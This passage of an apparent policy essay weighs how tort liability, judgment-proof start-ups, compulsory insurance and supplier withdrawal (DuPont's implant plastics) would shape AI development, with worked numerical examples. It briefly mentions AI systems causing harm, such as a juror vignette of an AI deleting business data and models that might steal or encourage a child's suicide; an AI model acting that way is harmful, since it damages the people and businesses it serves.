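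These arguments are plausible, but much of the evidence for them concerns the cost of compliance rather than tort liability. Engine cites estimates of tens of thousands of dollars in initial spending on notices, reports and impact assessments. Lyons's main examples are a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination and a New York City rule requiring yearly bias audits of hiring tools. A company has to meet these requirements whether or not it harms anyone. Under tort liability, a careful start-up might pay for insurance and never face a claim, while an unlucky one might go bankrupt. Figures for compliance costs can't show which outcome is more common.

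The legal scholar Kevin Frazier has raised a related concern that start-ups would have to follow different liability rules in different states, and he supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws. In reply, Weil warned in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that the moratorium would remove emerging forms of accountability and put no regulation in their place.

If Ball and the investors are right, liability will lead developers to make their models refuse whole categories of requests, and fewer developers will release weights. Start-ups will pay more for a smaller choice of models, and the market will become more concentrated. Ball and the investors do not expect a large gain in safety to make up for this. Ball thinks managers tend to ignore catastrophic risks because the losses are too extreme to plan for, so liability would discourage everyday uses without doing much to prevent a disaster.

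### Did limited liability cause the innovation?

Ball's list of industries does not establish that limited liability made them innovative. Industries that already look promising can win liability protection more easily, because they have money for lobbying and politicians want them to succeed. Governments wanted a Covid vaccine so badly that they would probably have paid heavily for one under any liability rule. Most software can't physically injure anyone, and this may explain both why it drew few lawsuits and why it was innovative, since companies could release unfinished products and fix them later.

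The list also contains only successes. A fairer comparison would include protected industries that stagnated and exposed industries that did well.

| | New products flourished | Development or supply fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liability limited | Software, social media, rocket launches, Covid vaccines | Nuclear power |
| Liability largely in force | Medical devices, prescription drugs | Older vaccines before Congress stepped in, raw materials for implants |

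All of Ball's examples of innovation belong in the upper left of the table. Congress capped the liability of nuclear power plants in 1957, yet Weil says the industry's development was almost entirely stifled. He attributes this to the cap together with safety regulations that Congress strengthened in 1974, and the regulations seem the more likely cause. Still, the case shows that limiting liability is not enough to make an industry thrive. Medical devices and prescription drugs show that it isn't always necessary either, since companies kept inventing new ones while patients could sue over many of them.

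Vaccines are the best evidence for Ball because manufacturers left the market when lawsuits were a serious threat. Congress then moved most claims into a separate compensation programme. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor whom Ramakrishnan quotes, credits this protection from lawsuits with reviving the market and encouraging research. The programme still compensates injured people, and by the estimates Ball cites, about 85% of its money reaches them, compared with about half of the money in ordinary tort cases.

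Vaccine makers captured little of the value their products created, and they were more exposed to legal costs than the leading AI developers are. A small developer that gives its model away would be a closer match, since it too creates benefits it can't charge for.

Stronger evidence would come from changes in the law that had little to do with how promising an industry looked. The device studies include two such changes, with conflicting results. After the Supreme Court protected fully reviewed devices from many state claims in 2008, litigation was no longer associated with fewer new products of that kind. But when states capped malpractice damages, inventors applied for fewer device patents. Ball's pattern may well hold for products with low profits and large legal risks, but it is much less certain to hold for innovation in general or for companies as rich as the leading AI developers.

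### Lawsuits alone would be too weak

Ramakrishnan thinks that Weil underestimates negligence law and that nearly everyone in this debate should worry more about what lawsuits can't do. Against Weil, he argues that a court can find someone negligent for doing something at all, however carefully they do it. In a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there. Similarly, Pennsylvania's highest court said in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use, even with a warning on the label.

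Society accepts unnecessary driving, so courts don't ask whether the SUV driver's trip was necessary. Ramakrishnan thinks society does not accept the release of a model that might steal or encourage a child to commit suicide. He looked for AI developers that had argued in court that nobody could have predicted or prevented their model's dangerous behaviour, and found none. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. If he is right, the gap that Weil wants strict liability to fill is smaller than it looks. But these are among the first cases of their kind, and companies may still try that defence.

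But Ramakrishnan does not think negligence law can keep AI safe by itself. A company can't pay more than it owns, and the prospect of being sued gives it a reason not to look closely for dangers. He calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", and wants government bodies or independent experts to check that developers are investigating and reducing risks before anyone gets hurt.

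Some of the limits apply even to harms of ordinary size. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Most claims also end in settlements, so judges rarely explain what a careful developer should have done. The three still wanted tort law to fill the gap until regulation arrived and to support it afterwards. Lobbyists have more trouble influencing many courts than a single agency, and a company that breaks a safety regulation will find it hard to persuade a court that it was careful.

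Ramakrishnan was more optimistic about tort law at the time. In a September 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, he suggested that detailed regulation might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now says they are emerging. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of its models had reached that point. Ramakrishnan changed his mind because of what models can do, not because of new evidence about how companies react to lawsuits.

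This position implies that the older studies, if they looked only at lawsuits, may credit liability with safety work that firms did partly for a regulator. American agencies can demand tests, reports or recalls from the makers of chemicals, cars and many consumer goods, and the FDA reviews the riskier medical devices before they go on sale. A car maker therefore has reasons besides lawsuits to look for dangers. The same liability could achieve less in AI, where regulation is much lighter. It could also achieve more, because the first few lawsuits might prompt easy improvements that no regulator has insisted on.

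Sharkey and Ramakrishnan both want safety reviews before release, but Sharkey expects lawsuits to bring risks into the open, while Ramakrishnan fears that they will keep risks hidden. Both could be right at different stages. The threat of lawsuits may discourage a company from running a safety test, but once it has run one, a court can order it to hand over the results.

Ramakrishnan argues that developers will take more care over familiar injuries but too little over the largest dangers, and that safety will depend mainly on whether governments act. He focuses on the leading developers and says less about start-ups, but by the same logic, a start-up with few assets has even less to fear from a large judgment.

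Lawsuits have weaknesses, but regulators might not do better. Weil doubts that any rules could guarantee the safety of frontier models, short of a ban on building them beyond a certain level. Ball says the agency that enforces American export controls on AI chips lacks the money and modern computer systems to do its job, despite support from both parties. An AI regulator could end up in the same position.

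### What the disagreement turns on

Galasso and Luo argue that the effect of liability depends on who bears it, how uncertain it is and how the industry is organised, so their view does not fully match that of any of these writers. For example, lawsuits that a large implant maker could survive gave its raw-material suppliers good reason to leave the business. A single answer for "AI" would hide such differences. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, reach a similar position from the legal side. They would apply negligence to some AI uses and harms, product liability or strict liability to others, and new legislation where none of these fits. A rule that works well for a company selling AI that reads scans might do damage if courts applied it to the developer of the underlying model.

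Even a flexible approach needs to know how AI companies will behave. The writers above make different assumptions about four matters of fact:

1. Do legal costs hurt AI start-ups more than they hurt the richest developers? a16z and Lyons think so, and expect lawsuits to leave the market to a few large companies. But a start-up with almost nothing to lose might also take risks that a rich company would avoid.

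2. Can a developer prevent harmful uses of a general-purpose model without blocking many useful ones? Weil's proposal works best if it can. Ball and a16z expect developers to protect themselves by making their models less useful for everyone.

3. Will the prospect of lawsuits change how a company tests and designs a model before a newer model replaces it? Sharkey expects companies to keep testing and monitoring their products because they could be sued. Van der Merwe and his co-authors point out that a final judgment can take years or even decades, although the threat of a long case may itself make a company careful.

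4. How much of the danger from AI lies in harms too large for any developer to pay for? If the answer is very little, evidence from older industries is a reasonable guide to how well liability would deter careless developers. If most of the danger lies there, those industries could show liability working well and still tell us little about the risks that worry Ramakrishnan most.

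## Rich developers and start-ups that cannot pay

Most companies in the older studies could pay what they owed. The largest AI developers usually can too, since some are worth more than a trillion dollars. But many of the firms that build on their models are start-ups with few assets. a16z expects lawsuits to ruin these start-ups but not the largest developers. Older economic theory predicts nearly the opposite, that the companies with the least to lose will worry least about being sued.

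### Losses beyond what a firm owns

A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone who has $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident like one that causes $30,000 of harm, because the victim bears the other $70,000. Such people engage in risky activities too often and take too little care when they do.

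In the earlier example, $1,000 of yearly maintenance on a delivery truck cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 3% to 1%. If the firm owns only $40,000, its expected cost under strict liability is $1,200 without maintenance and $1,400 with it, so it skips the maintenance. Under negligence, the firm isn't liable if it maintains the truck. Its expected cost is then $1,000 with maintenance and $1,200 without, so it does the maintenance. It would skip maintenance under both rules only if it owned less than about $33,000.

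Start-ups that cannot pay damages complicate Weil's case for strict liability. Negligence can give a poor firm a stronger reason to be careful, because taking enough care frees it from liability, whereas under strict liability care only makes liability a little less likely. This advantage applies only to precautions that a court can check, such as testing a product before selling it. It doesn't apply to inventing a better safety test, because a court would rarely expect that of a small company.

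Shavell's theory also explains why such firms often go without insurance. If someone with $30,000 in assets bought $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims. A risk-averse person might still buy it, but a firm that cares only about its average profit would not.

### Adding assets to the model

In the earlier formula, H is the expected liability cost once an injury has happened. If A is what the firm owns, the most it can lose is the smaller of H and A, and its research effort becomes

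x = (bN − bO) + (rO − rN) × min(H, A).

The earlier project has a value gain of 0.3 and an added risk of 0.2. At H = 2, a firm that can pay in full would get 0.3 − (0.2 × 2) = −0.1, so it drops the project. A firm with assets of 0.5 can lose no more than that, so it gets 0.3 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.2 and goes ahead. The table adds two safer technologies, with H = 2 throughout.

| New technology compared with the old | Assets of 2 or more | Assets of 1 | Assets of 0.5 |
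|---|---|---|---|
| Value +0.3, risk +0.2 | no project | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Value +0.3, risk −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Value −0.05, risk −0.1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | no project |

Unlike the rich firm, the poorest firm pursues the dangerous project and drops the safety project. Each firm's wealth in effect caps the damages it would pay. When a rich developer faces an ordinary injury claim, its assets A are far above the harm H, so the original formula still applies.

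These numbers are only illustrative, and the formula leaves out several things that matter to a start-up. Galasso and Luo include lost staff time and damage to reputation in H, and some of those losses continue after the money runs out. Founders who bankrupt a company in a scandal lose years of work and may struggle to raise money again. They also lose any profits the company would have made, so a start-up with $1 million in the bank and a popular product has more to lose than a failing one with the same balance.

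Investors could make a start-up more careful or less careful. A venture fund might insist on testing and insurance to protect its stake. But it also holds shares in many companies and can lose only what it invested in each, so it may want a start-up to take risks that the founders would rather avoid.

A new company also has no old product to improve on, so bO and rO are zero. Liability can therefore only reduce its effort on any given product, though it can still change which product the company builds. Suppose a risky design is worth 0.5 with an injury risk of 0.3, and a safer one is worth 0.4 with a risk of 0.1. At H = 2, a start-up that could pay damages in full would build the safer design, but one with assets below 0.5 would build the risky one.

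### What hazardous industries did

In 1973 Allied Chemical handed over production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and fumes occasionally stopped nearby traffic. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences Products $3.8 million, which the company never paid because by then it was worth $32. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) uses this case as an example of how a rich company might move a dangerous process out of reach of the courts.

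Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for the same behaviour across the American economy. They studied hazards that cause disease long after workers are exposed, which gives a company many years to arrange its affairs so that it never has to pay. Courts made liability for such diseases stricter in the early 1970s. Using regressions on the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980, they linked the stricter liability to a change in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors. They described the effect as "substantial changes" when they reprinted the study in 2002, and took it as a sign that large firms were spinning off hazardous work.

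However, the entry of small firms doesn't prove that anyone was trying to escape liability. If liability raises costs and leads established firms to produce less, newcomers that can pay for any harm they cause may still enter to meet the remaining demand.

Alberini and Austin tested the idea with data on toxic spills from 1987 to 1995, when the number of states with strict liability for cleaning up polluted sites rose from 27 to 40. At first, strict liability did not seem to reduce the severity of spills, but it appeared to once they accounted for states with worse spills being more likely to adopt it. Their results were also consistent with firms leaving riskier processes to small companies with less to lose. In a later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, they concluded more cautiously that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes but had not necessarily grown in number.

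The clearest test of limited liability comes from a 1998 Supreme Court ruling, *United States v. Bestfoods*. Under the federal Superfund law, the EPA can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million for the most serious ones. Before the ruling, if a subsidiary couldn't pay, some federal appeals courts held its parent company liable if the parent controlled the subsidiary or had the ability to. The Supreme Court limited this liability to parents that had directly operated the polluting plant.

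Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in regions where the ruling gave parents new protection with plants in regions where courts had already applied a narrow rule. They used data on 6,953 parent companies and made comparisons among plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. Over the next five years, plants whose parents gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by about 5–9% relative to the others.

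Akey and Appel found no measurable change in the plants' output or employment, but the plants made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to cut pollution. In Shavell's terms, the ruling reduced care without measurably changing the level of activity. The effects were concentrated in the subsidiaries least able to pay, as the theory predicts, because a parent's protection from liability matters only when its subsidiary runs out of money.

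Texas moved in the other direction in 2001, when it began requiring oil and gas producers to buy insurance for damage that they couldn't cover from their own assets. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, insurers based premiums on a company's ability to pay environmental costs and its safety record. If small drillers had been relying on bankruptcy to escape those costs, they should have changed their behaviour most.

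In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) found that they did. Among small firms, environmental outcomes improved substantially and production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production disappeared, and Boomhower thinks it may have cost society more than it was worth.

In Texas, business shifted from small producers to large ones, as a16z would have expected. But some of the small producers had apparently been competitive only because they left their environmental costs to other people. A shift toward bigger companies therefore does not by itself show that liability did harm.

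### How closely AI start-ups resemble small polluters

The general mechanism should transfer to AI, because it requires only that an owner keeps the profits from a risk and can avoid paying for the worst losses. The *Bestfoods* result applies most directly to a large company that puts a risky AI product into a subsidiary. An independent start-up has no rich parent company whose protection from liability a court could strengthen, though it may have investors in a similar position.

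There is less reason to expect an effect of the same size. Chemical plants were subject to many other environmental rules, which may have kept the rise in pollution small. The 5–9% estimate also averages subsidiaries that could pay for a cleanup with those that couldn't. A start-up with almost no assets and no regulator might respond more strongly, or less strongly if its founders care more about their reputation than the managers of a little-known landfill do.

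Small drillers are a better match for independent start-ups, but when a small Texas producer shut down, a larger company could supply the same oil. An AI start-up may be working on something that nobody else would build. If it closes, its customers may not find a substitute, and the product's inventor may move on to other work. Boomhower's finding is good evidence that compulsory insurance can improve safety among small firms, but weak evidence that it would do so in AI without much harm to innovation.

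The spin-off studies are harder to apply to AI. AI developers already sell access to their models to thousands of other companies because it is profitable, so the appearance of many start-ups around a new model doesn't show whether the developer wants to avoid lawsuits. If a developer kept its safe products and licensed out the dangerous ones, as Allied Chemical did with Kepone, that would be stronger evidence of that motive.

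The victims may also differ, since polluters mostly harm neighbours and workers, while many AI start-ups would harm their own customers. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) describes young companies that sell automated legal advice. These companies have little money but can serve thousands of people at once, so one systematic error could cause far more damage than they could pay for. If a tool gave 1,000 tenants the wrong deadline for an appeal and each lost $5,000, the company would owe $5 million, perhaps several times what it has.

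Pressure from customers may not make up for this. Amir and colleagues point out that people who turn to a machine because they can't afford a lawyer are poorly equipped to judge its advice. Many of these companies also limit their liability in their terms of service, so a user may recover nothing even when the company can still pay.

### Why liability may still favour large companies

A judgment-proof company can ignore the part of a huge claim that it could never pay, but it still has to pay to defend small ones. If it takes $300,000 to defeat a weak lawsuit, a start-up with $1 million loses almost a third of its assets, while a trillion-dollar developer loses a negligible share. Liability may therefore discourage the start-up too much from offering a slightly unreliable consumer product, which could bring frequent small claims, while doing too little to stop it from running a small risk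 of a very large accident.

Viscusi and Moore found that research fell where liability costs were very high relative to sales. Insurance can reconcile this with the idea that poor firms ignore liability. A start-up whose corporate customers insist on insurance must pay premiums every year, whether or not anyone gets hurt, and may have to cut research to do so. The finding should transfer to that start-up, but not to one without insurance, which can carry on as if most of the risk did not exist.

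Insurance prices could be unfair to careful newcomers. Insurers in Texas could look up a driller's safety record, but a new AI company has none. If insurers charge all new companies the same price, the careful ones will pay for the careless ones. If insurers also consider a company's ability to pay, as they did in Texas, a small company could pay more than an equally careful large one.

Lawyers' preference for rich defendants helps start-ups, because a lawyer who earns a share of the damages has little reason to sue a company with no money and no insurance. If lawyers sued Anthropic over a start-up's agent, as Ball worries they would, the burden would fall on Anthropic, although it could pass some of the cost on to start-ups through its prices.

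It is less clear that juries punish companies simply for being rich. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite research by Valerie Hans that found no support for this idea. The jurors Hans studied held corporations to a higher standard than individuals but were also suspicious of injured people who sued. A rich developer may attract more lawsuits than a start-up without losing a larger share of them.

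### When one defendant has no money

An AI accident often has several possible culprits, and some may be unable to pay. In an experiment published in November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each read two of four stories about a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and an AI system that deleted business data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system.

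About 36% of the jurors blamed the AI system in at least one story. Nguyen and colleagues then told all the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the blame again. In 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, at least some of that blame moved to the user or the victim rather than to the deployer. Some jurors had scaled up everyone's share in proportion, but in 27% of cases the user or the victim took on more than a proportional increase.

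One juror first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the juror assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user. Suppose the loss is $100,000, the user has no money, and each defendant owes only its own share. The victim then collects $30,000 from the deployer. If the deployer had kept its original 40% and taken over the AI's 15%, the victim would have collected $55,000.

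Who pays depends heavily on how state law treats the share of a defendant who can't pay. Some states make each defendant pay only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full damages from any defendant partly at fault. A third approach divides the missing share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. In a 1983 California case that Nguyen and colleagues discuss, the court left out an insolvent party's 50% share of the fault, which raised the other two parties' shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%.

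Suppose an AI accident costs a victim $1 million. A court finds a start-up 70% at fault, the developer of its model 20% and the victim 10%, but the start-up has no money left to pay damages.

| What the law does with the start-up's share | Developer pays | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|
| Each defendant owes only its own share | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $900,000 | $100,000 |
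| The others absorb it in proportion to their fault | about $667,000 | about $333,000 |

Under the first rule, a developer loses nothing when its customers cannot pay damages, so it has little reason to check whether they are insured. Under the second, it may charge risky start-ups more or refuse to supply them. Neither rule changes the maximum a start-up itself can lose.

The experiment can't show how jurors would divide fault between two AI companies, because the only company in each story was the deployer. Nguyen and colleagues expect developers and deployers to settle this by contract. That works less well when the deployer is a start-up, because its promise to reimburse the developer for damages is worth nothing once the start-up is bankrupt.

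In the last part of the experiment, the jurors learned how the law would turn their percentages into money. Some learned about joint and several liability, which would give a sympathetic juror a reason to find the deployer at least slightly at fault. Learning about this rule raised the share who did so by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Nguyen and colleagues found a small shift of 3.9 points in favour of victims when they pooled this rule with three others that have similar thresholds.

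This finding is mildly reassuring for rich developers who fear that juries will invent reasons to make them pay. But nobody told the jurors how much money each party had, and a real jury might guess that a famous AI company can afford the damages.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. They accept that this could slow innovation at smaller companies, but think the stronger incentive to prevent harm justifies it. Their experiment supports the concern that victims could go uncompensated. It did not measure how companies would respond to such liability, so it can't show that the gain in safety would outweigh the slower innovation.

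### Minimum assets or compulsory insurance

A government could instead act before anyone gets hurt, either by letting only companies with a minimum level of assets sell risky products or by requiring companies to buy liability insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares the two.

This example scales up one of Shavell's. Suppose many start-ups each have a product with a 10% chance of causing $10 million of harm, an expected harm of $1 million. Two-thirds of the products are worth $500,000, less than the expected harm, and should stay off the market. The rest are worth $1.5 million and should go ahead. A start-up with less than $5 million will launch even a $500,000 product, because a 10% chance of losing everything it owns costs it less than $500,000 on average.

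Requiring developers to hold at least $5 million in assets would stop the bad launches, but it would also shut out every start-up that has a good product and less than $5 million. Compulsory insurance for the full $10 million would cost $1 million at a fair price. No one would pay that to launch a product worth $500,000, but a company with a $1.5 million product could go ahead if it had the $1 million or could raise it from investors.

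Insurance works better in this example because care does not affect the risk. In practice care usually does, and how well insurance works then depends largely on what the insurer can observe. Suppose a company with $100,000 faces a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Cutting that chance by a tenth of a percentage point saves the company only $100 in expected losses. If it must carry $500,000 of insurance and the insurer notices the improvement, its premium falls by $500.

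If an insurer can't tell careful companies from careless ones, it charges both the same premium, and insurance may weaken their incentive to take care. A company that has spent $30,000 of its $200,000 on cover has only $170,000 left to lose. Shavell shows that a minimum asset rule can then be the better choice, because it doesn't weaken the incentives of companies that qualify.

An insurer could probably check whether an AI start-up keeps records, limits what its software can do without human approval and runs standard tests, but would find it harder to judge whether the staff take worrying results seriously. Amir and colleagues suggest that insurers should continuously monitor the accuracy of legal AI services and adjust premiums to match. Monitoring is easier for software than on an oilfield because a company can record every answer its product gives, though someone still has to work out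 which answers were wrong.

Insurers don't always use the information they have. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes cases in which insurers funded safety research and enforced codes of practice, and others in which they cut prices to win customers or encouraged customers to hide information. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks insurers have less to add where the risks are small or fall on customers, because market pressure already encourages care. The insurance mandate he proposes would cover only catastrophic risks at a few major developers.

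Shavell's analysis also makes compulsory insurance hard to justify when the likely victims are well-informed customers. A bank that buys a fraud detection tool can investigate the seller and demand proof of insurance. The case for compulsory insurance is stronger for products that endanger strangers or that buyers can't judge, such as legal advice. For these products, it looks better than a high asset minimum if insurers can check enough of what a start-up does. Requiring every AI start-up to buy insurance would add costs for many that are unlikely to cause losses they couldn't pay for.

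### What data would settle the question

The best test would resemble the one in Texas. It would compare a state that requires insurance for some AI products, such as automated legal advice, with a similar state that does not. Researchers would need to know each company's assets and insurance cover before the change, including those of companies that later closed. They would also need the number of harmful errors per thousand uses, since a product with fewer users will cause less harm even if it is no safer.

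If start-ups have been ignoring losses they can't pay, the companies with the fewest assets should improve most once they must buy insurance. If a16z is right, careful start-ups should leave the market as readily as careless ones, and researchers could tell the two apart by their error rates before the requirement. Researchers would also have to follow the products that disappeared. The loss to innovation would be small if larger companies soon offered something similar, as they did with Texan oil. Otherwise, the requirement would have deprived users of those products, a loss that a count of accidents would miss.

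## One model, countless uses

When a start-up can't pay for the harm it causes, its victims look for someone who can, often a supplier. The developer of a general-purpose model may supply thousands of companies and can't foresee everything they will do with it. The chemical company DuPont was in a similar position in the early 1990s. It sold plastics to many industries, and one small customer used them in jaw implants. The lawsuits over those implants led to the best-documented case of liability reducing innovation.

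### Five cents' worth of plastic

Vitek was the leading American maker of implants for the joint that connects the jaw to the skull. The FDA approved its implant in 1983, and oral surgeons liked it. Several years later they began to notice implants breaking apart and the bone around them wasting away. In January 1990 the FDA told Vitek to warn surgeons against implanting any more, and in June Vitek filed for bankruptcy.

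Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the raw plastic. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, report 651 lawsuits across more than 40 states. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont earned only a few thousand dollars from jaw implants in total. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

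DuPont had good reason to think the law protected it. As Brookings explains, courts generally held the supplier of a sound material liable only if it had taken a substantial part in designing the finished product. A company that sells to many industries can't know what every buyer will do with its goods. Chemical companies had relied on this rule for 30 years when selling to implant makers, whom they warned to make their own medical judgments. The rule protected DuPont from paying damages, but the company still had to pay to defend itself.

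At about the same time, patients with silicone breast implants were suing silicone suppliers such as General Electric. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped selling materials for permanent implants in 1992. In January 1993 DuPont wrote to its customers that there was now "a very strong presumption against sales to customers making permanent implants", meaning those that stay in the body for more than 30 days. Companies making temporary implants could still buy, but only under a contract that named the use and dealt with the risk. DuPont didn't change its policy for other medical devices.

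In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the rest wanted buyers to promise to cover any legal costs and to prove they had the insurance or assets to do so. The shortage affected products unrelated to jaws, including heart valves and pacemakers. It also spread beyond plastics. A senior executive at the device maker Medtronic said some established chip makers were refusing to supply chips for implants.

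### What happened to new implants

Galasso and Luo tested whether the withdrawal reduced invention. They searched the text of medical device patents for implant terms, then divided the patent office's narrow technical categories into those with mostly implant patents and the rest. Their difference-in-differences comparison covers 46,645 patents filed between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because inventors might have given up on those after seeing them fail.

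Before 1990, patenting in implants and other devices followed similar trends. Afterwards, the average implant category produced about one patent a year, 36% fewer than the 1.54 it would have produced if it had kept pace with other devices. The gap widened as more suppliers left, and by 1995 it was four times as large as in 1990. Both small and large firms patented less, though the fall was smallest among the six biggest patent holders, which could more easily offer suppliers insurance or buy materials abroad. Galasso and Luo (2022) reached the same main conclusions in the published version of the study.

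Lost confidence in implants could also explain the fall in implant patenting, as could device makers' fear of being sued themselves. But foreign firms selling implants in the United States faced the same patients and courts as American firms, and had easier access to suppliers elsewhere. Relative to other devices, implant patenting by foreign firms fell by about 0.1 patents per category a year, and patenting by American firms fell by 0.34 more than that. The number of implant operations also didn't fall measurably. The shortage of materials therefore seems likely to have caused much of the decline.

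Little of the fall in patenting came from firms moving their researchers to other devices. When Galasso and Luo excluded every firm that patented both implants and other devices, the estimated loss shrank only from 0.56 to 0.46 patents per category a year. In their later study of mass litigation, by contrast, defendants delayed the disputed product and did more work elsewhere in the same field.

Polymer research did not suffer, and patenting of the affected materials did not fall measurably, even at DuPont. A study that looked only at the main defendant would have missed the chilling effect on its customers' products. Studies of AI liability could miss a similar effect if they measured only research at the largest developers.

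Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. It exempted suppliers of implant materials and components from liability if what they sold wasn't defective and they had no part in designing, testing or making the implant. A supplier could ask a court to dismiss it from a case before legal costs mounted. By 2016 suppliers had used the Act in five cases and won them all.

Implant patenting by American firms returned to its old level relative to other devices four or five years after the Act. Galasso and Luo call this evidence only suggestive, because device makers had also been finding new materials and offering suppliers better insurance. Patenting never rose above that level to make up for the earlier shortfall, so the missing inventions were probably lost rather than delayed.

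Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at at least $4.1 billion a year. They base this rough estimate on what patients, doctors and manufacturers gain from one more device in four common categories. It doesn't fully subtract the harm the missing devices might have done, and some could have been as harmful as Vitek's.

### Why suppliers left instead of charging more

Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawal with a small model. A supplier sells the same input to implant makers and to a much larger group of other industries. The input is worth more to some implant makers than to others, so that at a price of p, a share 1 − p of them buy it. Production costs nothing, but each unit sold for an implant brings an expected legal cost of l, which includes legal fees, managers' time and the burden of not knowing how bad things could get. The supplier chooses the price that maximises

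(p − l)(1 − p),

which is p = (1 + l)/2.

| Expected legal cost per unit | Price to implant makers | Share of implant makers that buy | Supplier's profit from implants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.0625 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 1 or more | no sales | none | 0 |

Up to a legal cost of 1, the supplier raises its price and loses some customers. Above 1, no price that anyone would pay covers the risk. Polymer suppliers earned about 0.005% as much from implants as from other industries. On the table's scale, that would be a profit of 0.25 from implants and 5,000 from other industries, so they would hardly notice losing the implant business. Polymer research continued because those other profits paid for it.

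In hindsight, DuPont might have been able to charge enough to recover $40 million. If its sales for jaw implants came to $4,000, it needed to charge 10,000 times as much, or $500 per implant instead of five cents, and some patients would probably have paid that for a working jaw. But nobody knew the figure in advance, and suppliers and device makers would have struggled to agree on the risk. Negotiating a special contract with every small customer could also have cost more than the sales were worth.

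### Would AI developers withdraw too?

Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where liability could drive suppliers away, as it drove polymer suppliers out of the implant market. Those suppliers left because implants brought in a tiny share of their revenue, they knew little about their customers' risks, many customers were too small to pay damages, and lawyers could sue the supplier instead. Their departure did so much harm because implant makers had few other suppliers.

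A developer that earned a tenth of its revenue from hospitals would think much harder about leaving that market than DuPont did. But some uses of a model, such as answering questions about drug doses, may bring in very little money and still attract lawsuits. A developer can train its model to refuse those questions, whereas DuPont couldn't make a plastic that stopped working inside the body. AI developers are therefore more likely to withdraw from certain kinds of request than from whole industries. Each withdrawal would do less damage, but the developer would give up so little that withdrawals could happen more often, and outsiders might not notice them.

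Developers that keep their models on their own servers can also know more about their customers than DuPont did. They can set conditions and charge some customers more. But a request doesn't always reveal the risk. A request to interpret a scan looks the same whether a specialist will check the answer or nobody will. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that upstream developers are unlikely to predict the risks of every change others make to their models. Downstream companies may know too little about the underlying model to judge the effects of their changes.

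Knowing more can also expose a supplier to liability. DuPont could say that it had no part in designing the jaw implant, and the 1998 Act protects only suppliers that can say the same. A developer that helps a start-up adapt its model for medical diagnosis has a better chance of preventing harm but a weaker claim to be a mere supplier. If courts treated such help as a reason for liability, developers might offer less of it.

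Like Vitek, AI start-ups often can't pay damages, though hospitals and banks that use the same models usually can. A developer could require insurance from its riskier customers, as the remaining polymer suppliers did. This should be easier in AI, because a developer can offer the same terms to thousands of customers online. Start-ups that couldn't get insurance would still lose access to the model.

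AI developers' customers also have more alternatives than implant makers did. An implant maker that lost its polymer had to find another and show it was safe in the body. An AI start-up can often switch to a rival's model, although it has to retest its product. Switching helps only if rivals are still willing to serve the start-up. Polymer suppliers said in the survey that they didn't want to end up like DuPont, so lawsuits against a few companies drove away many others. Similarly, one large verdict against an AI developer could lead all developers to refuse the same requests.

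Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't charge them for the risk or cut them off, which puts it closer to DuPont's position, or in a worse one. A developer that gives its weights away may also earn nothing from the uses that get it sued, and its only sure protection is to withhold the next model.

However, DuPont's customers eventually ran out of plastic, whereas a downloaded model isn't used up. If developers stopped serving a sector, companies there could keep using older open models. Fewer products would disappear than in the implant case, but those that remained might be less safe because no developer would be watching for problems.

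### When should the supplier pay?

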